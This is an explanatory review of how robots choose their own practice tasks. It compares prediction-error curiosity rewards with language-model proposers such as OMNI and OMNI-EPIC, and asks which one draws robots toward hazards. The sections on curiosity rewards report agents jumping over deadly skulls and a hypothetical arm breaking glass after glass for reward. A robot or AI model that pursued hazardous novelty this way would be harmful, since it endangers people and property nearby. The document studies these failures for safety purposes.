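# Do language models that propose robot tasks share curiosity's pull toward hazards?

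## Robots that choose their own practice tasks

Most robots do tasks that people assign, but a few, so far mostly research machines, choose their own for hours at a stretch. They record the results, which engineers then use as training data. For example, a robot arm beside a kitchen counter might have a camera overhead and a sponge, a mug, a knife and a kettle within reach. It could wipe the counter, drop the sponge into the mug, pick up the knife by the blade or tip the kettle over. The task proposer is the component that chooses among these tasks. Its choices can create a hazard, which here means a credible chance that an interaction injures a person or animal, or damages the robot or its surroundings.

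Engineers have used two main methods to build systems that propose practice tasks for robots. The older method rewards the robot for outcomes it failed to predict, which can draw it toward rare and dangerous events. The newer method asks a language model which tasks are new, interesting or worth the effort. Researchers have not settled whether the newer method also draws robots toward danger.

### One turn of the loop

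When a language model chooses the tasks, each turn begins with a camera image. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text, turns the image into a description such as "sponge, mug, knife, kettle, counter". A language model, a network trained to continue text using a very large amount of mostly human writing, then uses the description to propose tasks in ordinary sentences. One model can do both jobs. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model receives an image of the scene and writes an instruction such as "push the object forward", and the robot arm runs this way for up to eight hours unattended.

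An affordance filter, a second model call, then rejects any candidate it judges unsafe or infeasible for this particular robot. Its prompt often includes a robot constitution, a list of natural-language rules about what the robot may do. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) ran a loop with both parts on more than twenty robots in office buildings. Other systems check different things. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plan to stack a cup on a full tray. The verifier rejects the plan as unstable and suggests clearing a block off the tray first. Yin and colleagues rely mainly on limits to the arm's joints and workspace, plus a routine that retrieves any object that drifts out of reach.

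The arm's policy, the learned controller that turns images and an instruction into motor commands, then attempts one of the surviving tasks, and something has to score the result. Scoring can be easy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a grasping project called QT-Opt in which seven arms made over 580,000 attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, helped by a simple check on each grasp and a simple way to reset the scene. Washing a cup has no such check, so a person or a model has to look at the cup.

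Last, the system adds the episode to the training data and the task to the task archive, the record of tasks already tried, which it uses to measure how new the next proposal is. The archive can hold more than task names. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a system tested mostly in simulation that saves successful behaviour as reusable code and failed attempts as short written lessons. To choose among new candidates, RATs multiplies a novelty term by a learnability term. The novelty term falls with each attempt, so for a pairing of object and skill that the robot has tried 24 times, it is a fifth of what it is for an untried pairing. The learnability term is highest when the skills involved succeed about half the time.

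### Why the practice should vary

A robot arm that wiped the same counter ten thousand times would be safe but would produce poor training data. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three training sets of equal size from a collection of over a million robot recordings. One set covered few settings, another covered few tasks (the ones most relevant to the coming test), and the third sampled broadly from the whole collection. After identical further training, the robots were scored from 0 to 1 on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. The average score was 0.33 with the few-setting set, 0.36 with the few-task set and 0.46 with the mixed set, even though only 59.2% of the mixed set contained the skills on the test, compared with 71.1% of the few-task set.

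Not all variety helps, though. Shi and colleagues also found that differences in how fast human demonstrators moved made learning harder. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), varied objects helped most with unseen objects, and varied scenes helped most with unseen scenes. With one training method in that study, the robot got worse after practising with one or four objects and improved only with eight. A proposer that keeps finding new things to handle is therefore useful, and it will soon need objects other than the mug.

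Some of the useful variety comes from failures. Yin and colleagues trained a video model to predict what a scene will look like after the robot moves, using either six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of the robot's own play. On successful grasps, the two versions had about the same visual error, 0.084 for demonstrations and 0.082 for play. Training on play lowered the error from 0.080 to 0.066 on missed grasps and from 0.086 to 0.074 on collisions. Human demonstrators mostly succeed, so their recordings contain few slips and bumps for a model to learn from. A robot can learn from dropping a sponge with almost no risk of harm, but learning the same way with a knife is more dangerous.

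### Two ways to choose

The older approach grew out of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) describes a case where this fails. A humanoid robot sits in front of a joystick that steers a toy crane, which can push a ball. If an engineer rewards only the movement of the ball, random arm motions will almost never touch the joystick in the right way, so the reward stays at zero and the robot has nothing to learn from.

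An intrinsic reward, which the robot computes from its own experience without reference to any assigned task, avoids this problem. One such reward, prediction-error novelty, grows with the gap between what the robot's model predicted and what the robot then observed. At the kitchen counter, a sponge that always springs back soon yields no reward, while a kettle lid that clatters off for the first time yields a large one. Oudeyer's robot used a related reward called learning progress, the recent change in prediction error or success rate. It practised whatever it was getting better at, first using its own hand, then the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

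Neither measure takes into account what the practice is for. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that explores a desk by hitting it at various speeds, where a person would try the drawer. The paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in that the robot cannot know something is interesting until it has tried it. Learning progress has a similar weakness. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) imagines an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns, learning a little each time. The proposed remedy is to use a language model as a source of human judgments about what is interesting, on the premise that people write about what they find interesting or boring. The model then supplies an interestingness judgment, a verdict that a task or state is worth exploring given what the robot has done before.

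In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave each of thirteen AI agents a simulated body on an island for thirty hours, told them to be curious and assigned them no task. The agents stacked blocks, climbed hills, drew patterns on the ground and tried versions of bowling and basketball. One threw a ring to see how far it would go, lost it in the ocean, and arranged blocks into a heart in memory of the ring. The simulator put the ring back at the next hourly reset. The episode hints that such an agent might break a real mug out of curiosity, but the island's only movable objects were cubes, a rock and a ring, so the study does not show much about how an agent would behave around knives.

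The two approaches also tend to score different things. Prediction-error rewards usually attach to states and actions, such as the camera image that follows a gripper movement. Language models usually evaluate whole tasks described in words, such as "put the sponge in the mug". A language model can reject a task before the arm moves, whereas a robot has to act before it can measure an actual prediction error, though some systems estimate in advance where their predictions are unreliable. The division isn't strict. Oudeyer's robot chose among whole goals based on learning progress, and Sancaktar and colleagues had a vision-language model compare pairs of camera images, then turned its preferences into a reward for individual states.

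### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Researchers often use one word for several qualities. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting, which the paper explains as "novel, surprising, diverse, worthwhile". A task can have some of these qualities without the others, and it can be dangerous or safe whichever of them it has.

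An event can surprise this learner even when the task is familiar, dull to watch and harmless. Suppose the arm has squeezed the sponge hundreds of times, and the sponge dries out overnight. The next squeeze meets a stiff block, and prediction error jumps. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) give the example of a driver who presses the unlock button and finds the car door still locked. Locked doors are familiar, but this one violates an expectation. In their account, surprise requires a failed prediction, while novelty requires only the lack of a close match in memory. *Novelty is not surprise* defines both as quantities a computer can track. Surprise depends on how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and the action, and novelty depends on how rarely that state has occurred overall.

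A task can be missing from the archive and still be uninteresting. Suppose the arm has slid the mug to many places on the counter, but never to a point exactly 31 centimetres from the wall. Its model predicts this slide correctly, no one would call the result worthwhile, and the mug is in no danger. A check for exact matches in the archive would count the task as new, but a check for similar tasks might well not.

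People can be interested in things that are neither new nor surprising to the robot. Suppose the arm has learned to push the sponge into the mug like a cork and lift both together. After fifty repetitions, the trick is in the archive and the robot can predict every step, but a visitor would still ask to see it again. A language model that has the archive in its prompt may rate the trick lower because it is no longer new, since OMNI's working definition of interesting includes being sufficiently novel. Human interest isn't a reliable guide to usefulness either. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched a maze of images for cash rewards. Some participants kept going into a region where their moves had random results, even after they had found the largest prize.

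A routine task can still be hazardous. For example, a robot arm might have carried a knife to the rack every evening for a year, past the spot where someone stands at the sink. It predicts the path almost perfectly, and nobody finds the task interesting, but the blade still passes within reach of the person's hand, and one stumble would be enough to cause an injury.

These properties often occur together. Tipping over a full kettle for the first time would be new to the archive, hard to predict, probably memorable to anyone watching, and dangerous if the water is hot. Safety depends on how often each kind of proposer suggests tasks that combine these properties.

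### The question

Among equally novel interactions, does a language model propose hazardous ones less often than a learner driven by prediction error seeks them out? Does the answer change when the language model is rewarded for novelty?

The comparison has to be made at equal novelty because a proposer that suggested wiping the counter all day would be very safe but would teach the robot almost nothing. A fair test would put the language model and the prediction-error learner at the same counter, match their choices by distance from the same archive, and count the hazards among the matched choices. It would also need a common unit, because the language model suggests tasks in sentences while the learner shows its preferences through movement. No published study appears to have run this test. Lee and colleagues call the undirected behaviour that reinforcement learning often encourages "potentially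 hazardous" on physical robots, but they also warn that what a vision-language model imagines can be unsafe to carry out. Their main result is about variety, so it doesn't settle which approach is more dangerous. The states their system visited had 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy (a measure of how widely and evenly the visits spread) of those reached by reinforcement-learning baselines.

An optimistic view is that models absorb a human safety prior, a tendency to treat dangerous actions as things to avoid, from human text or later training. If so, the model preferences that Sancaktar and colleagues use to favour the drawer over banging the desk would also favour the sponge over the blade. A more pessimistic view starts from the premise in *OMNI* that people write about what interests them. People write a great deal about knives, fires and accidents, so models may rate hazardous tasks as interesting.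 A third view is that the model's preferences hardly matter in the long run, because a loop that keeps rewarding untried tasks, as the RATs score does in part, will use up the harmless ones and leave the hazardous ones looking newest.

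## How prediction-error rewards can draw a robot to hazards

Common prediction-error rewards contain no term for danger. A robot that maximises such a reward will seek out a hazard only if the hazard is hard to predict, so how strongly hazards attract it depends on what it is predicting and how quickly it learns.

### Turning surprise into a number

The most direct design has the robot predict its next camera image pixel by pixel and rewards it for the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of leaves in a breeze to explain why this fails. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error never shrinks and the robot keeps watching the leaves.

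Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts a short description of the image instead. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and learns to work out from the features before and after a movement which action the agent took. Leaves give no clue about that, so the network has no reason to describe them. A second network takes the current features and the agent's action and predicts the next features. The reward at time t is

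rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action (in practice, the latest few images), φ(sₜ₊₁) is the list of features for that state, and φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the second network's prediction of that list. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and η is a positive number that sets the scale of the reward.

The features exclude the leaves, but they should include most hazards. Pathak and colleagues want them to cover anything the agent can control and anything that can affect the agent, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. A robot arm can tip a kettle, and a person's hand can get in the arm's way, so the features should include both.

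Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a stranger prediction problem. In random network distillation (RND), one network has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network learns to copy those numbers, using only the observations that the agent has collected. The reward, which they call an exploration bonus, is the copying error:

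i = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the observation, f is the fixed random network, f̂ is the network that copies it, and θ is the copying network's adjustable weights. The copy is accurate only for observations like those in its training data. The researchers tested this by training the copying network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on that other digit fell as the number of examples increased. RND comes closer to measuring novelty than surprise, because the copying network doesn't predict what an action will do.

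### Three routes from surprise to hazard

Dangerous states are rare in most robots' experience. An arm that has wiped a counter for a month has thousands of images of a dry counter and none of a counter covered in hot water, so the first flood would produce a large prediction error. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the lack of examples makes error a useful guide for exploration. A robot that floods the counter for this reason is doing what its designers intended, and it learns from the flood. But most rare states are harmless, and rarity alone gives the robot no reason to choose flooding the counter over balancing the sponge on the kettle, which it has probably never done either.

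Violent events also tend to change more of the scene. A model that predicts no movement will make a small error if an arm nudges a mug by a centimetre and a large one if the arm sweeps the mug across the counter. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, saw this effect in simulated robot arms. Their system, DySCOVER, rewards an arm partly for seeing images it can't yet reconstruct and partly for errors in predicting the results of its own movements. When the reward included the uncorrected prediction error, the arm made larger and less smooth movements, because these changed the images more and so produced larger errors. The comparison of movements comes from example runs, but the same logic should apply to any arm that appears in its own camera's view. On a physical robot, a fast swing could injure someone even during a harmless task.

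Some outcomes stay hard to predict no matter how often the robot causes them. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, imagine a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys don't move at random, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else. Shattering glass and splashing water are hard to predict in the same way.

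Harmless things can also produce prediction errors that attract a robot. As a comparison for random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues trained an agent to seek errors in predicting the next observation in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND. Randomness alone was enough to trap the agent, so a running tap in a kitchen might occupy a robot as much as a crate of wine glasses would.

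### Pushing mugs and breaking glasses

Suppose a robot can push a mug along the counter or push wine glasses off the edge, with a new glass each time, and that its prediction error starts at 0.8 for both actions. The robot quickly learns how the mug slides, but every glass breaks differently.

| Attempt | Error, mug | Error, glass | Fall in error, mug | Fall in error, glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
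| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

With raw prediction error as its reward, the robot at first has no preference between the mug and a glass. By the third attempt, breaking a glass earns four times as much reward as pushing the mug, and the robot will keep breaking glasses until someone takes them away. With learning progress as its reward, measured here as the fall in error since the previous attempt, the robot would choose the mug, because breaking glasses hasn't improved its predictions. If the error for the mug keeps halving, the reward for pushing it shrinks to 0.025 by the sixth push, and the robot will do better with a new object.

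Oudeyer describes a physical four-legged robot that explored in this way. It sat on an infant's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. One module learned to predict what each kind of movement would do, another tracked how fast the prediction errors were falling, and the robot usually chose the activity whose errors were falling fastest. Its movements were disorganised at first, but it then learned what it could do with the objects and that the other robot would respond. Oudeyer argues that rewards for novelty or surprise work less well in open environments, where many surprising activities can't be learned.

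Rewarding learning progress wouldn't save all the glasses, though. The robot has to break at least two to find out that the error isn't falling. If the errors happened to be 0.85 and then 0.75, it would record 0.1 of progress and might break a third. A heavy pan doesn't shatter, so the robot could soon learn to predict where it lands. Pushing the pan off the edge might then earn as much as pushing the mug, and the reward would be the same if someone's foot were underneath.

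Progress is also hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do it, which helps explain why researchers kept using raw error. The 2019 study of disagreement avoids having to track errors over time. It trains several models on different random samples of the robot's experience, then rewards the robot for actions on which their predictions differ:

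rₜ = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, K is the number of models (five in the experiments), fₖ is the prediction of model k, and f̄ is the average prediction. The symbol Σₖ adds up the squared differences for all the models.

After enough broken glasses, all five models would predict the same average scatter of shards. Their predictions would still be wrong each time, but they would no longer differ, so the reward would fall toward zero. Pathak and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. An image of a 1 always led to a random digit from 2 to 9, while an image of a 0 led to another 0. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the unpredictable change, whereas disagreement fell almost to zero for both. The disagreement formula doesn't include the result of the action, so a robot can calculate the reward before it moves.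 It would probably still break the first glass, because five models that haven't been trained on falling glasses are likely to predict different results.

Other corrections have the same aim. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) rewarded agents in simulated mazes for observations that changed the agent's internal estimate of its situation. Random observations hindered agents that sought prediction errors, but these agents resisted them. DySCOVER's correction compares each error with the error that the robot should have expected:

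r = max(0, log(e + ε) − log(b + ε))

In this formula, e is the error in predicting a movement's result, b is another network's estimate of the usual error for that movement in that situation, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm from failing at zero. If a falling glass gives an error of 0.8, the reward is zero when b is also 0.8, and the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, when b is 0.4.

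In the example runs, the arm moved more smoothly with this correction. The system also learned to reconstruct images more accurately. Its error was 14.5% lower than with a reward for unfamiliar images alone, compared with 6.8% lower when the reward included raw prediction error. In a scene with loose objects, however, the arm still moved them. The farthest it moved any object in a run averaged 17.9 cm with the corrected reward, compared with 12.2 cm with the reward for unfamiliar images alone.

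Human curiosity may have a limit that these formulas lack. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) reviews theories in which people's interest rises with the intensity of a stimulus, measured by qualities such as novelty and complexity, and then falls as anxiety takes over. Neither reward has a counterpart to anxiety. A raw-error reward keeps rising as prediction error grows, and a learning-progress reward falls when events are too complicated only because the robot has stopped learning from them.

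### Jumping over skulls

The clearest sign that these rewards can lead to danger also comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's character searches rooms for keys while avoiding deadly obstacles. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the game's points plus the RND bonus. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!.

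They suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high. Their plot of the bonus during one episode fits this explanation. Eight of the labelled spikes occur when the agent narrowly escapes an enemy, four when it loses a life, and only three when it passes a difficult obstacle.

The explanation is tentative, and the paper describes the behaviour without measuring how common it was. Skulls and disappearing bridges also move or change, so an agent near them sees more varied images than it would in an empty room. That alone might have kept the bonus high.

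The researchers also reduced the penalty for dying by letting the agent count bonuses it could earn after a "game over". They defend this choice with the example of a player named Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If Alice treated the end of the game as the end of all future reward, she might be too cautious, since dying really only means having to replay the early rooms. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the calculation continued past "game over". Some of the agents' risk-taking may therefore have come from this choice and not from the RND bonus.

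### A restart that robots don't have

In the same year, an overlapping group of researchers found that curiosity could keep agents alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended, so death was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death usually was boring because it sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks grows more complicated the longer the agent survives, and the wall returns to its familiar uniform shape when the agent runs out of lives.

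Agents with ICM-style features scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, even though they never saw the score. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at arranging a game so that curiosity leads the player onward. People don't arrange kitchens to guide curiosity in this way. Even in a few of the games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Curiosity rewards can also discourage some collisions, because predictable outcomes earn little reward. In the ICM experiments, an agent rewarded only for curiosity learned to walk along the corridors of a 3D maze without bumping into the walls, presumably because hitting a wall produced much the same view every time. A robot arm might likewise learn to avoid a solid cupboard, but only after hitting it.

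These results are compatible with the skull-jumping. An agent can stay near a skull because narrow escapes are unfamiliar, but avoid contact because contact sends it back to the first room. For a robot, though, a narrow escape is already a hazard, since a small error could injure someone.

Breaking a gripper doesn't send a robot back to the start. A bent finger stays bent, so every grasp goes slightly differently from what the model predicts, and errors rise even on tasks the robot had mastered. A reward for raw prediction error could therefore increase after damage, at least until the model adapts. A broken glass likewise leaves many new objects on the counter. A person can provide a sort of restart by putting a fallen knife back, but only for accidents that a person can reverse.

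A failure that stopped the robot completely would also stop the reward, but the robot would have to experience such failures before it could learn to avoid them. In most of the RND experiments, software agents played 128 copies of a game in parallel and collected nearly two billion frames, so they could die many times without harming anything. Learning this way isn't practical for an engineer with one robot arm, because it could mean breaking hundreds of grippers.

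### Evidence from physical arms

The 2019 study of disagreement included a physical robot arm with three objects on a table. The arm could only choose a point on the table, an angle, and whether to push or grasp, which ruled out many dangerous movements. A person replaced the objects after 100 interactions, or sooner if none remained in front of the arm. After training on disagreement, the arm touched an unfamiliar object in about 67% of its moves, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The policy trained on prediction error was probably the least likely of the three to break anything, because it had barely learned to touch the objects. Pathak and colleagues used different training methods for the two rewards, and the method for prediction error needs far more data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

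In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) put a robot arm in two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, with a knife, a hanging pan, a pot, a fridge and cupboards. ALAN rewards the robot for visible changes in the scene and for disagreement among its models about what will change. It removes the robot's own body from the images so the arm can't earn a reward just by moving. An older method, LEXA, focused on predicting the arm's appearance and never picked up the knife. ALAN picked it up while exploring, and afterwards did so in 60% of trials when the researchers gave it a picture of the goal.

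As the arm got better at finding and moving objects, it gained more access to hazardous ones. The researchers counted lifting the knife as successful exploration, along with pushing, lifting or knocking over the pot. People stepped in during training "for safety reasons" and when an object, such as a fallen knife or pan, ended up where the arm couldn't reset it. The paper gives no figures for damage. The researchers chose which object the arm started beside in each run, so the experiment can't show whether the reward would have led the arm to the knife without their help.

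### How strong the pull is

Raw prediction error probably pulls robots toward hazards, but the pull seems to be moderate and to depend on the circumstances. The robot must be skilled enough to reach and move things, and have few harmless things left to learn about. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge turned to the skulls only after collecting the points they could reliably get. The pull should also be stronger where damage creates an unfamiliar scene than where an accident leads to a reset. None of these experiments measured how often a physical robot chose a hazard over an equally new but harmless alternative, so any estimate of the effect's size relies on games, simulated arms and reasoning from the formulas.

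Comparing events of equal novelty also removes one of the three routes to danger, because the hazard is no longer rarer than the alternative. If a flooded counter and a sponge on a kettle are equally unfamiliar, RND should reward them about equally. A robot rewarded for errors in predicting outcomes would still tend to choose the flood, because water changes more of the scene and is harder to predict. Learning progress, disagreement and DySCOVER's correction all reduce the reward for events that stay unpredictable, though a robot using any of them might still flood the counter once or twice. A fair test of language models should compare them with a learner that uses one of these methods, since raw prediction error is the easiest version to beat.

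## How a language model judges whether a task is interesting

A reward for learning progress steers a robot away from breaking glass after glass, but the robot could still rearrange silverware forever. Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to avoid this problem by having a language model sort tasks into interesting and boring ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue against using a formula for novelty because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If an engineer rewards a robot for new arrangements of objects on a counter, the robot can collect the reward by moving a sponge a centimetre at a time. Counting only moves of more than 20 centimetres would close that loophole but leave others open. They argue that hand-written definitions of interestingness keep failing like this, while people can recognise an interesting task without defining one. A language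 model trained on human writing might have picked up the same ability.

Goodhart's law applies to the language model too. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once another system optimises for its ratings. If an engineer trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, the generator might eventually find uninteresting tasks that the model still rates highly. The researchers suggest correcting the model with human feedback as often as necessary, but they didn't test this.

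### From success rates to practice time

The main version of OMNI starts with a fixed list of tasks and sets how often the agent practises each one. At regular intervals, the agent attempts every task. The system then corrects each success rate for luck, using the rate that an agent would achieve by moving at random:

corrected rate = (success rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate)

If random movements knock the sponge into the sink 20% of the time and the agent manages it 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.5.

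The system keeps two running averages for each task. The recent average moves a tenth of the way toward each new corrected rate, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way toward the recent one. A gap between the two means that the agent's ability is changing. Learning progress is the size of that gap after a function f has stretched it:

learning progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

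The function magnifies differences between low success rates. Averages of 0.2 and 0.1 give a learning progress of 0.19, while averages of 0.9 and 0.8 give only 0.015. The agent therefore practises mainly tasks it still often fails. On a physical robot, those would include tasks where it still drops things. Learning progress is an absolute value, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

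To turn these scores into weights, the system subtracts the average from each score, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of the scores' spread), and converts the result, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The system automatically puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting group. It then prompts a language model with this task as one the agent does well, and the model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring by comparison. Of the remaining tasks not labelled boring, the one with the highest success rate joins the interesting group next, and the process repeats until every task has a label. The system then multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

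Here is an invented example with five tasks at the kitchen counter, in order of success rate. It assumes that the model labels the two variations on sliding the mug as boring.

| Task | Learning progress | Weight | Share of practice without the model | Label | Share of practice with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the counter | 0 | 0.17 | 6.7% | Interesting | 14.6% |
| Slide the mug to the wall | 0.3 | 0.69 | 27.0% | Interesting | 58.7% |
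| Stop the mug 10 cm short | 0.3 | 0.69 | 27.0% | Boring | 0.06% |
| Stop the mug 11 cm short | 0.3 | 0.69 | 27.0% | Boring | 0.06% |
| Lift the knife | 0.1 | 0.31 | 12.3% | Interesting | 26.6% |

Without the language model, the robot would spend 81% of its practice sliding the mug to slightly different places. With the model, those two variations take up almost none of its practice, and the knife's share more than doubles because fewer tasks compete with it for time, even though it is no more interesting than before. The calculation doesn't account for danger, so removing trivial tasks gives more time to whatever remains. The model could keep the robot away from the knife only by labelling that task boring, because the format has no label for a task that is interesting but unsafe.

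### The Crafter test

Zhang and colleagues tested this method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They chose 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which asked the agent to repeat a task a set number of times (such as "collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 extremely challenging ones. The challenging tasks were decoys that the researchers assumed the agent would always fail, so they recorded a success rate of zero for them.

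GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, judged whether tasks were interesting. The table shows each method's median results over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
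| All tasks equally often | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 | 78% |

GPT-3's labels worked about as well as perfect labels the researchers had written by hand. In BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where an agent fetches objects and opens doors, agents learned eight tasks with GPT-4 as the judge, four with learning progress alone, and one with equal practice on every task.

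The Crafter result is limited evidence of a human-like sense of interest. GPT-3's prompt included three worked examples that all labeled repeats of a mastered task as boring, so GPT-3 could have done well by copying that pattern. In a shorter experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a program that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions, and the program did about as well.

GPT-3 did better than the similarity program when the list also included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The similarity program could treat a combination as new because its description was longer and different. GPT-3 was better at identifying combinations that offered little new to an agent that could already do both parts. This is evidence that a language model can detect redundancy that simple comparisons of wording miss.

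GPT-3 also made the mistake of labelling "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". The agent didn't understand English, so it had to learn each phrase separately. With synonyms like these on the list, agents guided by GPT-3 learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned by agents guided by learning progress alone. After the researchers explained the problem in the prompt, the number rose to 393. A model that judges tasks for a physical robot could make a similar mistake about risk, for example by treating "carry the knife" as routine when the gripper is worn and slippery.

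The main Crafter experiments can't show how the model treats danger, because Zhang and colleagues removed the game's survival component. Agents didn't have to fight enemies or find food, and the researchers dropped survival tasks. They wanted to know whether an agent could make a pickaxe, and an unlucky fight would have obscured the answer. In a smaller experiment in the original game, with three runs for each method, agents guided by GPT-3 again learned the most. But the researchers still measured success at tasks, so the results don't show whether GPT-3's choices led agents toward monsters or away from them.

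### Proposing tasks in a simulated kitchen

The last experiment in the OMNI paper is closer to household robotics. It uses AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulator, whose kitchen has a knife, a kettle, a stove and a wine bottle. The agent can pick things up, slice them, switch them on and fill them with liquid. GPT-4 receives the tasks the agent does well and those it can't yet do, then proposes three more rather than choosing from a fixed list as before. It also writes code to check whether the agent has completed each one. The learning-progress calculation then divides practice among the accumulated tasks.

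In the one exchange that Zhang and colleagues print, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Its stated reason was that the agent should try simple interactions with objects it already recognised. The knife was one of only three such objects, so the example isn't evidence that GPT-4 chose it for being dangerous. It does show that GPT-4 didn't rule out knife tasks for an agent that couldn't yet pick up an apple.

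Agents learned 13 tasks when GPT-4 proposed them, two when the system combined learning progress with randomly generated tasks, and none when it practised random tasks equally often. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 60%. The researchers tested each method only on tasks it had sampled itself, and a random task could require up to ten steps in order, so much of GPT-4's advantage probably came from proposing easier tasks. The paper doesn't report how many proposals involved blades, heat or breakage.

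GPT-4 also translated the random tasks from code into English, and one printed translation contains an error. The code requires a knife in a pot, but GPT-4 wrote that the agent should put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. A language model can evidently add a hazard by accident, without judging the task interesting.

### Inventing the task and its world

In *OMNI-EPIC*, language models invent tasks and program the simulated worlds where a robot practises them. An archive stores the description and code of every task, including those the robot failed to learn. To start a cycle, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five successes and five failures. It measures similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent each task's meaning.

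Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads the retrieved tasks and writes a description of a new one, then writes the code for it in a separate step. The code specifies where the objects are, how they move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. The system discards the task if GPT-4o judges it uninteresting. The researchers added this check because Claude sees only part of the archive, and because models often find it easier to evaluate an idea than to come up with a good one. If the task passes, a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars* trains on it, starting from the skill the robot learned on the most similar task it has mastered.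 If the robot keeps failing, the system revises the task and eventually archives it as a failure.

When the researchers removed the requests for interesting tasks from Claude's prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check, the system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks. The range also narrowed when they removed the archive. Asking for interesting tasks therefore widens the range, but the researchers didn't measure whether the additional tasks involved more hazards.

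### Novelty, usefulness and safety in the prompts

Both papers print their prompts in full, so it is possible to check what the researchers told each model to look for.

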